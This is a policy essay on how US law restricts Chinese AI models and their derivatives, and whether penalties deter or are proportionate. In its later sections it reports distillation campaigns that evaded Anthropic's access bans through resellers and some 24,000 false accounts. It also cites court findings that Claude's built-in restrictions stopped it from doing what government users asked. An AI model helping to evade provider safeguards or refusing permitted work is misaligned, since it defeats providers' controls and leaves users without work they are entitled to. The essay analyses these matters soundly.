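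A ban on hosting would work best for models in a public catalogue. Amazon can remove R1 from its catalogue in minutes. But if a customer rents an ordinary server and loads a private fine-tune of R1 onto it, Amazon normally doesn't know what the file contains and would have to inspect customers' data to find out.

### Developers and the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other parties to whom Americans may not send certain goods, software and technology without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on it. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* notes that Commerce is likely to refuse the licence. Anyone who illegally supplies a listed company faces the same penalties as someone who breaks a Commerce ban on foreign technology.

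The list therefore restricts what companies can supply to a developer, but derivatives are built from models the developer has already released. Commerce listed Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. An American chip company can't sell Zhipu restricted processors. But in June 2026 Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and the listing doesn't stop an American company from downloading the model, fine-tuning it and selling the result.

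Axios's description of an Entity List designation as "effectively cutting off U.S. access without a license" is misleading for open weights. Even paying Zhipu for access to its hosted model isn't automatically illegal. An American engineer who pasted unpublished, controlled designs into a prompt might break the law by sending them to Zhipu, but not by using its model.

Treasury sanctions would come closer to a ban on the developer, because they can prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered sanctions "on the table". Sanctions would stop payments and contracts, but their effect on free downloads is less certain, as with Huizenga's bill. The exemption for informational materials may apply to them too.

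### Published weights under export law

American export rules generally don't apply to information or software that its owner has published, that is, made available to anyone without restrictions on passing it on. The exclusion protects ordinary activities such as posting a scientific paper online. The January 2025 rule on model weights also expressly excluded published weights.

A derivative can lose this protection if its maker keeps it private. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own data. Export law generally doesn't restrict the resulting weights if the company posts them for anyone, including Zhipu, to download. But the company probably needs a licence to send the same weights privately to Zhipu, even though Zhipu built most of the model.

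The exclusion comes from Commerce's own regulations, so the department could narrow it, but only for future releases. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

The most obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips, which developers need for their next model even if they have shared the last one widely. A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department can also control unpublished weights and perhaps access to hosted models. The case for chip controls is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Chinese developers closed much of the gap during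 three years of chip restrictions, though this doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the restrictions.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter about the company's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in Willison (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and that this was the first American export control on an AI model itself.

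Bullock (2026), in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first making a public rule. The licence requirement covered any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied even inside the United States, because export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country.

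Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. If it had left the models running, some foreign customers would have kept using them, and the company would have risked breaking the law with each one. So it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whose access the government had not restricted. Its other models stayed available.

The legal theory was open to question because Commerce had earlier advised that letting customers use software on a provider's own servers was not in itself an export of the software, and Anthropic's customers never received the weights. The dispute ended before a court could decide. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Commerce had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July and that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

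Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter to Anthropic. Zhipu can't have built the model overnight, so the letter could at most have changed the release's timing and marketing, though Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to it. Anthropic could obey its order by turning off Fable 5, but Zhipu could not have recalled GLM-5.2 even if both governments had ordered it to. The letter also had no effect on student models already trained on Fable 5's answers.

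### The enforcement record

The table shows how far the government is known to have used these powers by early December 2026.

| Who is bound | Authority | Possible sanction | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 2018 supply-chain act | Must stop buying and remove products; no fine | The DeepSeek order |
| Federal contractor | FAR 52.204-30 and the False Claims Act | Lost contracts, debarment, triple damages | No public case over a derivative |
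| Cloud provider or model hub | Commerce's power over foreign technology | Ban on transactions; fines or prison | Considered for Chinese models |
| Supplier to a listed developer | Entity List | Fines or prison | Zhipu listed in 2025 |
| Developer of a hosted model | Export licence letter | Fines or prison | Anthropic, June 2026 |

No contractor is publicly known to have paid a penalty over a derivative. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the DeepSeek order is new and whistleblower cases under the False Claims Act begin under seal. The first order under the supply-chain act came only in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded the software company Acronis AG from certain contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* explains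 that existing contractors with the clause had to check for Acronis products and report any they found.

No court challenge to the DeepSeek order has become public either. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", but Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek. Under the act, a company has 60 days after notification to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. If DeepSeek received notice in July, that deadline has passed. If publication was the first notice, the deadline is 19 December.

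Such a challenge would be difficult. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the same court read the act broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. A company like Perplexity might find the order even harder to challenge, because the act lets parties that received notice file the petition and bars most other lawsuits and bid protests. A contractor could still bring a claim under its own contract.

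The government has also held back from listing Chinese developers. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the previous year, but that Commerce had not published the decision. More than 100 other companies were waiting. Commerce had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, because officials wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. No new listing of a Chinese AI laboratory has been reported since, and in August Axios still described the list as a tool the administration could use.

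The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) reports that a version naming Baidu appeared in February 2026 and was quickly withdrawn. Being on the list doesn't bring sanctions, but a new law will bar the Pentagon from buying from listed companies in coming years.

The clearest known penalty for reusing another company's weights is still Naver Cloud's elimination from South Korea's national AI competition.

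## Whether penalties deter use or are evaded

No contractor is publicly known to have paid a penalty over a derivative, so nobody can yet measure how well such penalties deter use. The incentives are easier to work out, and other restrictions, including one on published software, give some idea of how people respond.

A fall in declared use of DeepSeek's R1 is poor evidence that a ban on it works, because DeepSeek's name disappears from a company's paperwork whether the company stops using R1 or hides it. A company that switches to a permitted model avoids the penalty lawfully and does what the government wanted. One that renames R1 and certifies that its product contains nothing from DeepSeek has probably committed fraud.

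### Avoiding a ban and evading it

The table compares the main routes with the five scope tests, which are based on a model's developer, its descent, any added training, the outputs it was trained on and the components of a product.

| Route | Lawful? | Scope tests it escapes | Cost to the user | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a permitted model | Yes | All five | Higher prices, migration work | Ordinary bills from the new supplier |
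| Keeping the model out of covered work | Yes, if the separation is real | None, but the work falls outside the rule | Running two systems | Internal policies, access logs |
| Moving the work abroad | Depends on the rule | None, but the rule may not apply there | Staff, offices, data transfers | Contracts, invoices, network traffic |
| Training a replacement | Yes | All five, or all but the outputs test if it learns from the restricted model | Millions of dollars for a capable model | Computing bills, training logs |
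| Renaming the model | No, if the company then certifies falsely | None, though it gets past a list of names | Almost nothing | The weights, employees' knowledge |
| Leaving the base model to a supplier | Not if the company knows what it is | None, but the user can plead ignorance | The supplier's margin | The supplier's files, bills and staff |

The cost of switching away from a banned model depends on the price of the cheapest permitted model that can do the same work. Fortune (2026) lists the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. At those prices, a company would save $2 million a year by moving about 41 billion output tokens from Fable to V4 Pro. Most users would lose less per token if V4 Pro were banned, because their cheapest permitted substitute is rarely Fable. Under the DeepSeek order,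 it could be Alibaba's Qwen, even though most of the government's worries about DeepSeek also apply to Qwen.

A ban on all Chinese models would be more burdensome. According to Bot Mutiny, the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash noted that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

The federal clause covers only what contractors use to perform the contract, so they can run a permitted model on the agency's project and keep R1 for everything else.

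Companies gain little by moving work abroad. A contract clause applies wherever the work is done, so an American contractor can't avoid it by having its Dublin office run R1 on an agency's project. A company without federal work has no reason to move because it may already use R1 at home. Moving would help only under a ban tied to American territory, such as the import ban in Senator Hawley's bill.

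Training a replacement costs far more than the other routes. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but US security agencies say this figure leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Training the replacement on R1's answers would be cheaper, but the DHS order might then cover the result.

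Renaming the model is the easiest way to evade penalties but gives the least protection, because comparing the weights would still identify the model and the company's engineers know what they downloaded.

A company that buys a finished product and leaves the choice of model to its supplier is harder to judge. If the company asks which model is inside and gets a false answer, it hasn't evaded anything, but deliberately not asking could make it liable under the False Claims Act. Using a supplier also means that people at two companies know about the model, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

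### When it pays to comply

A firm that thinks only about money will comply when

p × F > S

A penalty deters a firm from using a restricted model if p × F is at least S, where p is the chance in a given year that the government catches and punishes the firm, F is what the firm would then lose, and S is what it saves each year by keeping the model. The smallest penalty that works is therefore S ÷ p. The economist Gary Becker built the modern theory of deterrence on this kind of comparison in 1968.

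If a firm saves $2 million a year by using a banned derivative and has a 5% chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $2 million ÷ 0.05, or $40 million, to deter it. At a 2% chance, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. Existing uses are harder to deter than new ones because switching also costs money. If switching would take $1 million of engineering work, the firm saves $3 million in the first year by not switching, and the penalty at a 5% chance of punishment has to exceed $60 million.

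If the government inspects 10% of suppliers a year, its test detects 90% of derivatives, and 55% of the resulting cases succeed, then a supplier of derivatives has about a 5% chance of being punished each year (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.55). A perfect test would raise that chance only to 5.5%, while inspecting twice as many suppliers would double it. Better statistical tests will therefore add little to deterrence as long as agencies inspect few products. Whistleblowers probably add more, because they can report a company that no agency had planned to inspect.

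Few fines come near $40 million. The export-control statutes allow a criminal fine of up to $1 million. Leaving aside the threat of prison, a 5% chance of being fined that much outweighs a saving of no more than $50,000 a year. Small suppliers also can't lose more than they have, so if a start-up is worth $5 million, no fine will outweigh a saving above $250,000 a year at the same odds.

Losing federal business can cost a company enough to deter use. Debarment generally lasts up to three years. Over a full three years, a contractor that makes a 10% profit on federal sales would lose about $40 million if it sold the government $133 million a year, and about $100 million if it sold $333 million a year.

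The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $2 million, but people may not. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than for that of severe punishment. A large company's lawyers may react more strongly than the formula predicts, since they have little to gain from a cheaper chatbot and a lot to lose from debarment.

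### Contractors, other companies, individuals and foreign users

Federal contractors have the best reason to comply. They may use R1 elsewhere, so hiding it gains them only what it saves on the contract itself. Suppose a court would award the government three times the full contract price. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is 15% of the price, and hiding R1 is profitable only if it saves more than that. If the chance is 2%, the saving must exceed 6% of the price.

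A model's running costs are probably a small part of most contracts, so treble damages alone could deter most contractors. The exception is a product that consists mainly of a model, such as a chatbot service, where the saving could well exceed 15%. The break-even point would also be lower if a court valued the government's loss at less than the full price.

Other American companies face no legal penalty for using Chinese models, so F is close to zero and the condition fails at any rate of detection. The Commerce Department has power over foreign technology, but it has not used that power against a model. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, therefore overstates the gap when it says the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

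Companies have acted as if they expect no penalty. Fortune reports that Coinbase's chief executive said publicly in June 2026 that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab praised Kimi K2.6 on social media for outperforming the Anthropic models it had used before and costing less. The House inquiry into such use was already under way.

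The disclosure rule that the Trump administration was considering in November would change both numbers. If companies had to list their Chinese models on their websites and did so honestly, p would be close to 1, and a firm saving $2 million would comply if it expected to lose more than that in business. It is unclear whether customers care that much. Airbnb's use of Qwen became public in 2025, and the company was still using it a year later.

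Individuals save little by using a restricted model, but they are also unlikely to be caught. Suppose Hawley's bill became law and someone saved $200 a year by running a downloaded model at home. A $1 million fine would outweigh the saving if the annual chance of conviction exceeded one in 5,000. With two million such users, reaching that rate would take about 400 convictions a year, each with the maximum fine. These users would be hard to find because their computers send nothing to DeepSeek.

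American penalties mostly can't reach foreign users unless they sell to US agencies or depend on American suppliers. Restrictions on American models may also push these users towards Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on China's Qwen two days after Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen. Rio can't have made its model in two days, so the restriction didn't cause that project, but the restriction may have made similar projects elsewhere more attractive.

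### Use of Chinese models before and after the restrictions

American companies' use of Chinese models has grown sharply since governments began restricting them. The most detailed figures come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Park, in the news outlet Forkast, cites a CNBC investigation that found Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens American companies used there in the first half of 2025. Their share was at least 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46% by mid-2026.

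According to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), Bloomberg put Chinese models' share of that usage at roughly 60% in July, and another estimate put it at 63% in the first week of that month. The estimates must use different definitions, since they differ for nearly the same weeks, but both show a steep rise. Over the same period, American states and foreign governments barred DeepSeek from official devices, and Congress banned it from Pentagon systems.

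The number of derivatives has also grown. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

The same pattern continued around the DeepSeek order, which DHS published on 20 October 2026. The figures below are in trillions of tokens. September's come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), October's from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and November's from 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). The national totals appear to include only the most-used models, so they don't add up to the platform's total.

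| Week in 2026 | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Leading Chinese models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |

DeepSeek grew faster than the group. Its leading model processed 41 trillion tokens in the October week, and its two leading models together processed about 80.5 trillion in the November week.

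These figures don't show that the order failed. It binds only civilian agencies, and OpenRouter serves customers worldwide, so every agency could have stopped using DeepSeek without visibly changing the total. The order's timing also complicates the comparison, because DHS issued it in July but didn't publish it until October, and agencies that received it in July may have acted before any of these weeks.

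DeepSeek had also just released a new version. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash-1017 led OpenRouter's ranking in the week ending 25 October, with 33.6 trillion tokens. A cheap new model could easily have attracted more customers than DeepSeek lost because of the order.

The growth of agents also distorts the token counts. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. An agent may call a model dozens of times in one task and reread its own work each time, so a model popular for agents can gain tokens much faster than it gains users.

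The results differ when measured by spending. 陈 reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on implementing software, the largest category of spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. None of these figures include companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers.

A better test would compare DeepSeek use before and after the order at American companies with federal contracts and at similar companies without them. If only the contractors cut their use, the order would be the likely cause. Nobody has published such a comparison.

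Companies may also have discounted the threat of wider penalties. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* reports that DeepSeek grew more popular with American users while the administration held off on blacklisting it. In July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House defended open-weight models in general and condemned only covert, large-scale distillation. A company that had only downloaded Kimi could reasonably conclude that it was not the target.

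### Proxy accounts on American models

The best-documented evasion of an AI restriction involves access to American models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access anyway, through commercial resellers and false accounts. About 24,000 accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

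The resellers spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic nevertheless identified the three developers with what it calls high confidence. It matched technical records to one another and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it was collecting the answers for. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

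The US government's accusations are broader. In their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the developers allegedly used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, starting no later than late 2024. The agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5.

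According to The Next Web, the agencies also describe a grey market in access to American models and operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not a claim that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google had disclosed similar activity in February.

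The weak point in deterrence here was the penalty. Anthropic detected the campaigns and named the developers, but the only penalty it could impose was closing their accounts, which were cheap to replace. By early December the US government had not announced sanctions on any of the six developers for distillation. Federal contractors, by contrast, face severe penalties but a low chance of detection.

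The Next Web reports that the agencies also advised providers to reduce the gain from distillation by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Training on worse answers would make the student model worse. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and would have no way of knowing.

A company hiding a derivative of a Chinese model would leave fewer traces than these developers did. Anthropic could study the exchanges because each one passed through its computers, but using downloaded weights creates no such record.

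### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The closest precedent with measured effects for penalising the use of published software is the American sanction on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide the link between payer and recipient on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people each have one deposit in the pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal.

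In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers made its programs impossible to change, so nobody could switch them off. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The Treasury listed the programs' addresses on Ethereum and prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The following month it clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the source code.

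Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect with data from January 2020 to December 2023. Use fell immediately and stayed low:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |

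The market value of Tornado Cash's token, which gives holders votes on how the service develops, fell by about 60% within days of the sanctions announcement. It had risen until the day before the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the sanctions.

The pools' balances recovered better than the number of transactions did. After the sanctions, the three pools for smaller deposits together held about 2,360 ETH more on average than before. The pool for deposits of 100 ETH held about 4,310 ETH less, so the four pools combined still held less on average than before. The pre-sanctions average includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were still filling, which makes the recovery look better than it was. Even so, Brownworth and colleagues consider that Tornado Cash remained a workable privacy tool.

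Some of the fall in use probably came from lost access rather than fear of punishment. The main websites for using Tornado Cash went offline, and some exchanges blocked transfers involving the listed addresses. The programs still worked, but ordinary users had lost the easiest ways to reach them.

Companies further from the users cooperated less. On Ethereum, firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks for the ledger. Builders could obey the sanctions by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, but many did not during the first year, and the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose.

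This changed after a federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023. Six Ethereum users had sued, arguing that the Treasury had no authority to sanction a program. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that legal clarity strongly affects whether companies cooperate.

The ruling may not have been the only cause. On 23 August federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. The builders changed their behaviour at about the same time, so the study's data can't easily separate the effects of the ruling and the charges.

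Users could still get their transactions through because one firm, Titan Builder, kept accepting them. Titan built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks and soon handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions among the 12 large builders in the study. The share of blocks with such transactions fell by only an estimated eighth or so after the ruling, though this result is statistically weak. Without Titan and one smaller builder, the share fell by about two thirds. A single firm that refuses to cooperate can therefore keep a service running, but the service then depends heavily on that firm.

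The two largest proposers, which chose about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. Proposers earned as much as 23% less in fees from blocks with these transactions. Brownworth and colleagues infer that proposers who didn't cooperate with the sanctions had philosophical reasons, though some may have accepted whatever their software selected.

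On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned the Texas ruling that had upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The emergency-powers law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

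The prosecution of Storm, one of the people who wrote the programs, continued after the Treasury lost its power over them. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, for which he faced prison. The jury could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

### Where the comparison fails

Tornado Cash depends on other people using it, whereas a model does not. When most depositors left Tornado Cash, the remaining users became easier to identify. If 70% of R1's users gave it up, the rest would get the same answers as before. Anyone could publish a copy of Tornado Cash at a new address, but its pool would start empty and offer no privacy, while a copy of R1 would work as well as the original from the first day.

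Each Tornado Cash transaction also needed a builder and a proposer, whereas a model's user needs an intermediary only when someone else hosts the model or when first downloading the weights. A sanction on Amazon or Hugging Face might work as the loss of the Tornado Cash websites did, by making the restricted model inconvenient for new users, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

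Use fell by roughly 70% under the sanctions, but they were much broader and far stronger than the DeepSeek order. They applied to every American and carried criminal penalties. Ethereum's public records made the fall measurable, but no comparable record would show whether companies had stopped using R1 on their own servers or had started hiding it.

The appeals ruling is a limited guide to how courts would treat models. The DeepSeek order rests on the 2018 supply-chain law, which doesn't require the government to show that it is blocking anyone's property. Treasury sanctions on a set of published weights would raise the property question more directly. DeepSeek can't recall copies of R1, much as Tornado Cash's developers couldn't stop their programs. But it claims copyright in the model and licenses it to users, so a court might treat weights differently.

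### Who is deterred

Penalties probably deter large federal contractors, at least in their government work. These companies have a lot to lose and can usually comply at modest cost by using a permitted model for that work only. Small suppliers whose whole product is a model have more to gain from hiding it, and may have too little money for a large penalty to deter them.

Hosting companies and websites that distribute models would probably also obey a clear ban, because they are few, easy to identify and not dependent on any one model. The experience with Tornado Cash suggests that they would respond more to a credible legal threat than to an ambiguous order, and that use would shift to hosts that refused to comply, perhaps outside the United States.

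The present rules give other American companies almost no reason to stop using these models, though they could change their minds if they expected a wider ban. Cursor's maker told Congress that it might phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, even though it faced no penalty. None of the current American proposals is likely to deter people who run models at home, whom the government would rarely find, or users in other countries, over whom it has little power.

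Penalties for using a restricted model are least likely to deter criminals. Whoever used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 already risked prison for the break-ins, so an extra penalty for using that model would hardly have mattered.

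## Whether penalties on derivatives are proportionate

A penalty can persuade people to give up a restricted model and still cost more than it protects. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union assess government measures for this with a proportionality test, which asks four questions:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Can it help to achieve that aim (suitability)?
3. Would a milder measure work equally well (necessity)?
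4. Do the benefits justify the harm (balance)?

Suppose a government orders its agencies to remove R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, from their own computers. If the aim is to keep employees' prompts out of China, the order is unsuitable, because a model running on the agencies' computers sends nothing to DeepSeek. The order could help if the aim is to get rid of hidden faults, but the question is then whether testing the model would work as well.

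American law has no general test of this kind, but parts of it come close. Section 4713 of the 2018 supply-chain act, as set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), requires an agency head who wants to exclude a supplier to first determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Similarly, when the interagency council recommends an order like the one against DeepSeek, it must discuss the milder measures it considered and why they would not have been enough.

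The constitutional guarantee of due process also requires fair notice. A law has to make reasonably clear what it forbids, and the government normally has to give a company notice and a chance to reply before penalising it.

American free-speech law limits restrictions on published information. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, but courts haven't settled whether model weights are, since people can't read them. If weights are protected, even a restriction unrelated to a model's opinions must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale on the ground that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data. A ban on downloading R1 1776 couldn't rely on that reason. If the government objected to a model's political slant, it would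 be restricting speech for its content, which courts rarely allow. Purchasing bans raise fewer of these problems, because a government can generally choose what it buys.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts have recently applied the less-intrusive-measures requirement to an AI model, though not to a derivative. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", but the company refused to drop those two limits.

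On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes:

- Section 3252 of the defence code, which dates from a 2011 act, covers national security systems. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them.
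- Section 4713 covers information technology more widely. It concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to surveil, deny or disrupt its use.

Both sections require the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on section 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures before declaring them unavailable. His letters to Congress also left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, and that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help. Lawfare likewise argued that the government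 doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop working with a vendor.

The evidence for the hazard was also weak. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without first giving the company a hearing. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

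On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. At the May hearing, the judges had asked whether the Pentagon had less intrusive ways to end the relationship, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that its use in an overseas military operation had led to a dispute. Lin had given such incidents much less weight. One of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

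The judges disagreed mainly about intent. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

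The ruling matters for derivatives because the 2018 act uses the same definition of supply-chain risk for orders like the one against DeepSeek. If Claude's refusals can count as a risk without hostile intent, R1's refusals to discuss Tiananmen might too. DHS would then not have to show that DeepSeek had planted anything in the model. This case would be harder to make against R1 1776, because Perplexity trained most of those refusals out of it.

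The appeals court weighed the harms in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a conflict. That comparison would be harder to make for a rule on derivatives, because the rule could affect hundreds of companies that the government has never identified.

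On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the exclusion under section 4713 stands, despite Lin's ruling against the designation under section 3252.

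### Objections to penalising derivatives

A company that builds on a restricted model may have had no part in the conduct that led to the restriction. In July the White House accused Moonshot of making Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable through a platform designed to evade detection, and of using export-controlled chips in Thailand. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* objects that Washington turned to sanctions and blacklisting when the alleged wrongs were fraudulent access and smuggled chips, rather than open weights. A start-up that fine-tunes Kimi K3 to translate recipes has taken no part in either alleged wrong.

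Supporters of a purchasing ban can reply that it isn't a punishment. A government may refuse a car with a defective airbag even if the carmaker bought the airbag in good faith. This is a good argument for excluding or removing a product, but it doesn't justify fining or debarring the company. Those penalties should depend on what the company knew, as liability under the False Claims Act already does.

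A derivative may also lack the hazard that justified the restriction, as the experiments on R1 1776's censorship show. Removing such a derivative costs money and protects nobody. However, nobody can prove that a model contains no planted fault, and an agency with thousands of products can't examine them all. It may be sensible to make the supplier show that a derivative is safe, at least if it helps to run a power grid.

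That reply is much weaker for a tool that summarises public comments, and it doesn't apply to data transfer, which an agency can check by looking at its network traffic. If the only worry is that nobody can see inside the model, the reply also applies to every other model with the same problem. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A restriction on DeepSeek's derivatives needs a further reason, such as the Chinese state's power over the company that trained the original.

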